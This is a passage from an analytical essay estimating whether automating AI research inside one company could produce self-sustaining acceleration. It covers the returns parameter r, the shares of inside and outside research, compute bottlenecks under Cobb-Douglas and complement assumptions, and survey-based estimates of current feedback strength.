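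Millions of copies of an AI system wouldn't necessarily do the work of millions of researchers. Eth and Davidson add that the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, roughly the number that frontier companies already employ.

Running more copies of an AI also doesn't make it a better researcher. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from how much it produces per unit of compute. The resulting condition has two parts, and each divides an observed growth rate by the growth of research input. Counting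 contributing researchers broadly therefore inflates both parts for a company that automates alone.

When measuring a company's own progress rather than the frontier's, rivals count as outsiders too. In the earlier example of three equal companies, a company's own staff at first supply half of its effective research, so a tenfold increase in their contribution raises the total 5.5 times. Once secrecy cuts the weight on rivals' research to 0.1, its own staff supply 83%, and the same increase raises the total 8.5 times. Secrecy leaves the company with less outside research to draw on, but it makes the proportional boost from automation larger.

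### Would outsiders gain from automation too?

The calculations so far assume that outsiders get nothing from the company's AI. In practice, companies sell access to their models, and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have already used AI agents to set records. If AI speeds up outside research too, it matters much less how inside and outside research combine. Suppose outside research rises threefold while inside research rises tenfold. Total input then grows 6.5 times if the two are interchangeable, about 5.5 times under Cobb-Douglas, and 4.6 times if they are strong complements.

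Outside automation also strengthens the loop. If a 1% gain in the company's efficiency raises outside research by a fraction ψ (psi) of 1%, the Cobb-Douglas condition becomes:

(s + (1 − s) · ψ) · r > 1

With equal shares, an r of 2.2 and a ψ of 0.5, the left side is 1.65 instead of 1.1. If ψ is 1, outsiders gain as much as insiders and the full broad r applies. The broad estimate therefore applies when everyone who contributes to frontier progress automates at the same pace.

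*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models something similar on a larger scale, with several research sectors where advances in each sector help the others. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. That result also relies on higher output paying for more research, a feedback loop that a company with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't have.

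There are several reasons to expect ψ to be well below 1. Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, and have begun to restrict access to some. Outsiders also have fewer chips on which to run automated researchers or test their ideas. And if automation mainly helps outsiders rediscover what the company already knows, it adds little to the frontier.

### Experiments need compute

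Even a company that did all the effective research itself would need chips for its experiments. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant thinking wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

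Whitfill and Wu work out what this does to the condition for runaway progress when the company's stock of chips is fixed. In the notation used here, their results are:

- If thinking can easily replace experiment compute, r must be above 1, as in the simple loop.
- Under Cobb-Douglas, (1 − κ) · r must be above 1, where κ (kappa) is compute's share of research input.
- If thinking and compute are complements, β must be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

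The Cobb-Douglas condition has the same form as the one for the inside share, because in both cases automation multiplies only part of the input. Ho and Whitfill put κ at about two thirds, so they divide r by three. This brings all their central estimates below 1, including the one from published papers. Their estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to about 0.32.

The two corrections also combine. Suppose that OpenAI's staff and compute, growing at 1.15 a year, supply half of the effective research, and that outside research grows at 0.15. The broad r is 1.1 / 0.65, or about 1.7, well above the narrow 0.96. Multiplying by the inside share and by the one third that comes from thinking gives:

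0.5 × 0.33 × 1.7 ≈ 0.28

This is slightly lower than the 0.32 from the narrow count. With these weights, the company's loop fades under either definition.

The answer depends heavily on whether Cobb-Douglas, which sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at 1, is a good description. Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity with two versions of their model and got conflicting results. Both versions use data on how companies changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means the two can readily replace each other, and one below 1 means they are complements. The basic version gave 2.58. A version that counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

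The results differ because compute got cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so much that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and they rely on a guess that research compute was always a third of training compute.

If frontier-scale experiments are essential, the usual ways around the limit help less than one might hope. Extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size lets a company run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain, so it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. Better algorithms don't help either in that version of the model, because they improve experiments and frontier training runs equally. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about such workarounds, but they still lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when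 the stock of chips is fixed.

Informal evidence also suggests that the number of researchers matters less than one might expect. In *notfnofn's shortform*, the forum user notfnofn asked how many researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of frontier progress. One person who replied, counting outsiders who work on frontier methods, estimated that the number would have to fall about 15-fold if people left at random, with a range of about 7-fold to 69-fold. The assumptions behind this estimate are mostly guesses. Another participant thought a company's best researchers were worth 10 to 50 times as much as its weakest in good standing, so losing the right hundred people could slow progress far more than random departures would.

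One counterargument is that thinking must matter, because a company with all of OpenAI's chips would surely make much slower progress if its staff thought ten times more slowly and the best of them were only as able as OpenAI's typical technical employee. But this is compatible with thinking and compute being strong complements. The slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas researchers at real companies say they are short of compute. Losing staff could slow progress substantially even if adding millions of automated researchers sped it up only modestly.

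A company could also relax the limit by using revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as a separate feedback loop that is slower than software improvement.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues compare current feedback with the level needed for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They split the loop into three links and multiply them:

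r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per log unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho, Denain and colleagues' method for putting models on one scale. One log unit of efficiency, a factor of about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points. Their r is 1 because they take efficiency, staff and chips to be tripling each year. The middle link, the gain in research productivity per point, therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

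To estimate the actual figure, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, so the gain per point is:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9%

The whole loop then has a strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

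The 9% is probably too high an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research. If it accounts for a third and compute for the rest, even a true fourfold gain would raise research effort by only about 3% per point.

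But an average since early 2025 may understate the current level. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point of capability to add more as models improve and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

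The threshold is sensitive to the measure of efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But this calculation combines a new figure for efficiency with older ones for staff and chips, and research input is probably growing faster too.

Widening the definition of research input seems to have nearly as large an effect. Suppose the companies supply half of the effective research, and outside research grows at 0.15 a year. With the companies' input growing at 1.1:

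g_E = 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.63

r = 1.1 / 0.63 ≈ 1.8

The threshold falls from 15% to about 9% per point, and current feedback appears to have reached it. But the engineers' 9% applies only to research inside the company. If outsiders gain nothing, total research effort rises by about half as much, and the loop's strength is roughly 0.5, slightly below the 0.56 from the narrow count.
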